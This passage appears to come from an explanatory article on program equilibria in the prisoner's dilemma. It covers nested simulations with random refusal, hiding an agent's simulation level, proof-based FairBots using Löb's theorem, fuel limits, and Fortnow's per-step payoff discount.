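The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round of a repeated game, because its agents have seen no earlier moves. The real game corresponds to the last round, and only its payoffs count. An ordinary repeated game adds up the payoffs from every round, usually with less weight on later ones, but the average payoffs are the same. If the device grants each request with probability *p*, the real game comes after exactly *k* simulations with probability *p*^*k*(1 − *p*). That is also the weight of round *k* + 1 in a repeated game where each round counts *p* times as much as the one before and the weights add up to 1.

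Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection. An agent that has seen only cooperation has a 1 − *p* chance of being real, in which case it gains 3 by defecting. If it is simulated, the agents above it see the defection and defect too, so the real agents get 2 instead of 4. Cooperation is therefore stable if 3(1 − *p*) ≤ 2*p*, or *p* ≥ 0.6.

With these payoffs, the device can refuse far more than 1% of requests. If it refuses 30%, it runs 2.3 simulations on average and reaches 50 of them in about one match in 56 million.

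As in other repeated games, good outcomes aren't guaranteed, because mutual defection is still an equilibrium and so are some unfair arrangements. For example, one agent might insist on defecting against a cooperator whenever the number of simulations is divisible by 10.

### Why the agents mustn't know their level

However many simulations an agent has seen, the chance that exactly *n* levels are above it is *p*^*n*(1 − *p*).

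The dispute over how to count copies in Newcomb's problem hardly matters here. Within one match, an agent sees any particular simulation count, such as 12, at most once before choosing a move. Kovarik and colleagues show that most of the rival counting methods agree on the probabilities in that case.

A hard limit on the number of simulations undermines this uncertainty. Suppose the device grants requests with probability 0.8 but never runs more than three simulations. Agents who see three, as happens in 51% of matches, know they are real and defect. Agents who see two can work out that any agents above them will defect regardless, so they have no reason to cooperate either. The same reasoning applies to agents who see one simulation or none.

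Kovarik and colleagues point out that a limit like this turns the device into a repeated game with a known maximum length. In the prisoner's dilemma, players then don't cooperate in equilibrium. But in games that have several equilibria when played once, players can sometimes cooperate despite a known last round.

In practice, a high limit might do little harm. With a 1% chance of refusal and a limit of 500, an agent that defected only after seeing 500 simulations would gain about 0.02 points per match on average. An agent's author might not bother to reason backwards through 500 levels for such a small gain. An unknown limit is even safer. Kovarik and colleagues imagine a human overseer who has to pull a lever for each simulation and eventually loses patience. Cooperation can survive this if the agents always think that another pull is likely enough.

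They also describe a case where hiding the level should be easy. Two donors each authorise a trusted third party to give up to $100,000 to a charity on their behalf. Each donor submits a program that takes only a list of the donations made in the nested simulations and outputs a donation. The third party runs every program and can give each run the same amount of fuel, so the programs can't use fuel to tell which level they are on. If the programs instead had to pay through their owners' online bank accounts, the third party would have to build convincing copies of the banking systems.

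### Proofs instead of copies

A program that analyzes its opponent's source code without running it creates no copy that could detect a shortage of fuel. The original FairBot by Barasz and colleagues works this way. It searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if there is one, and defects otherwise.

Unlike two mimics, two of these programs don't need each other's answers first, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Under this theorem, if a proof system can prove "if statement *P* has a proof, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*.

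Let *P* be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If *P* has a proof, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates and will therefore cooperate, making *P* true. The proof system can prove this implication from the text of the two programs, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove *P*. Both programs therefore find their proofs and cooperate. Unlike a text comparison, this method still works if one program has an extra space.

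The programs have to search for a proof of cooperation. If each instead searched for a proof that the other defects, and defected if it found one, the same argument would show that both defect.

An unlimited search never ends if there is no proof to find. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld describes a 2019 paper by Andrew Critch that adapts Löb's theorem to searches that cover only proofs up to a given length. Two FairBots with such limits still cooperate if both limits are high enough, even if the limits differ.

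Searching for a proof can take far more fuel than a small budget allows. If proofs use an alphabet of ten symbols, there are 11,110 strings of up to four symbols. A program with 10,000 units of fuel couldn't check them all, even at one unit each. A practical program would need a much more efficient search, or its author would have to supply the proof in advance.

If the search for a proof stops too soon, the program defects against an opponent that would have cooperated, just as BudgetBot does. But if the proof system is sound and the proof accounts for the opponent's real budget, any cooperation the program predicts will happen, so an opponent can't trick it by cooperating only when it is being simulated. A proof may be difficult or impossible to find for an opponent such as a large neural network, though a simulator could simply run it.

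*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) considers a proof-based program playing against an ε-grounded FairBot. In the simplest case, the proof-based program cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". The ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates by chance or runs the proof-based program and copies its move, so the statement is true and has a short proof. The proof-based program finds the proof and cooperates, so FairBot cooperates too.

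Limited fuel can break this agreement, because the ε-grounded FairBot has to run the proof-based program's whole search. If FairBot can pass on only 9,800 units and the search needs more, it gets no answer, and if its default is to defect, the statement is no longer true. To be safe, the proof-based program would also have to prove that its own search fits within its opponent's fuel.

### A price instead of a limit

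Fortnow replaces the limit on computing time with a discount. A program can run a chain of simulations of any length, but it loses a little of its payoff for each step.

Suppose each step multiplies a program's payoff by 1 − 10^−5, so that 10,000 steps reduce it by about 10%. If each level takes 200 steps, two ε-grounded FairBots average 3.33 at ε = 0.01 and 3.92 at ε = 0.1. Under a hard limit of 10,000 units with a default of defection, they averaged 3.03 and 3.99. A small ε still lowers the payoff, but a long chain no longer changes either program's move.

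A copy's budget is also no smaller than the original's, so a program can't use its budget to tell that it is being simulated, although a clock that counts from the start of the match would still reveal this. Idling for 9,950 steps before defecting no longer works against a mimic, because the mimic can wait for the answer and defect too. The idling program then gets about 1.8, less than the 2 it would have got by defecting at once.

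The organiser still has to stop programs that loop forever, but can wait until the payoffs are nearly worthless. After a million steps, a program keeps less than 1/20,000 of its payoff. If a stalling program outlasts a simulator by running for nearly that long, the 7 points it wins are worth about 0.0003 points.

However, a simulator that waits a million steps also loses almost all of its own payoff. Its author will probably make it give up much sooner, for example after 10,000 steps, and will need to choose a default move for that case. If the default is to cooperate, an opponent that reads the code can idle for slightly more than 10,000 steps, defect, and keep about 90% of the 7 points.
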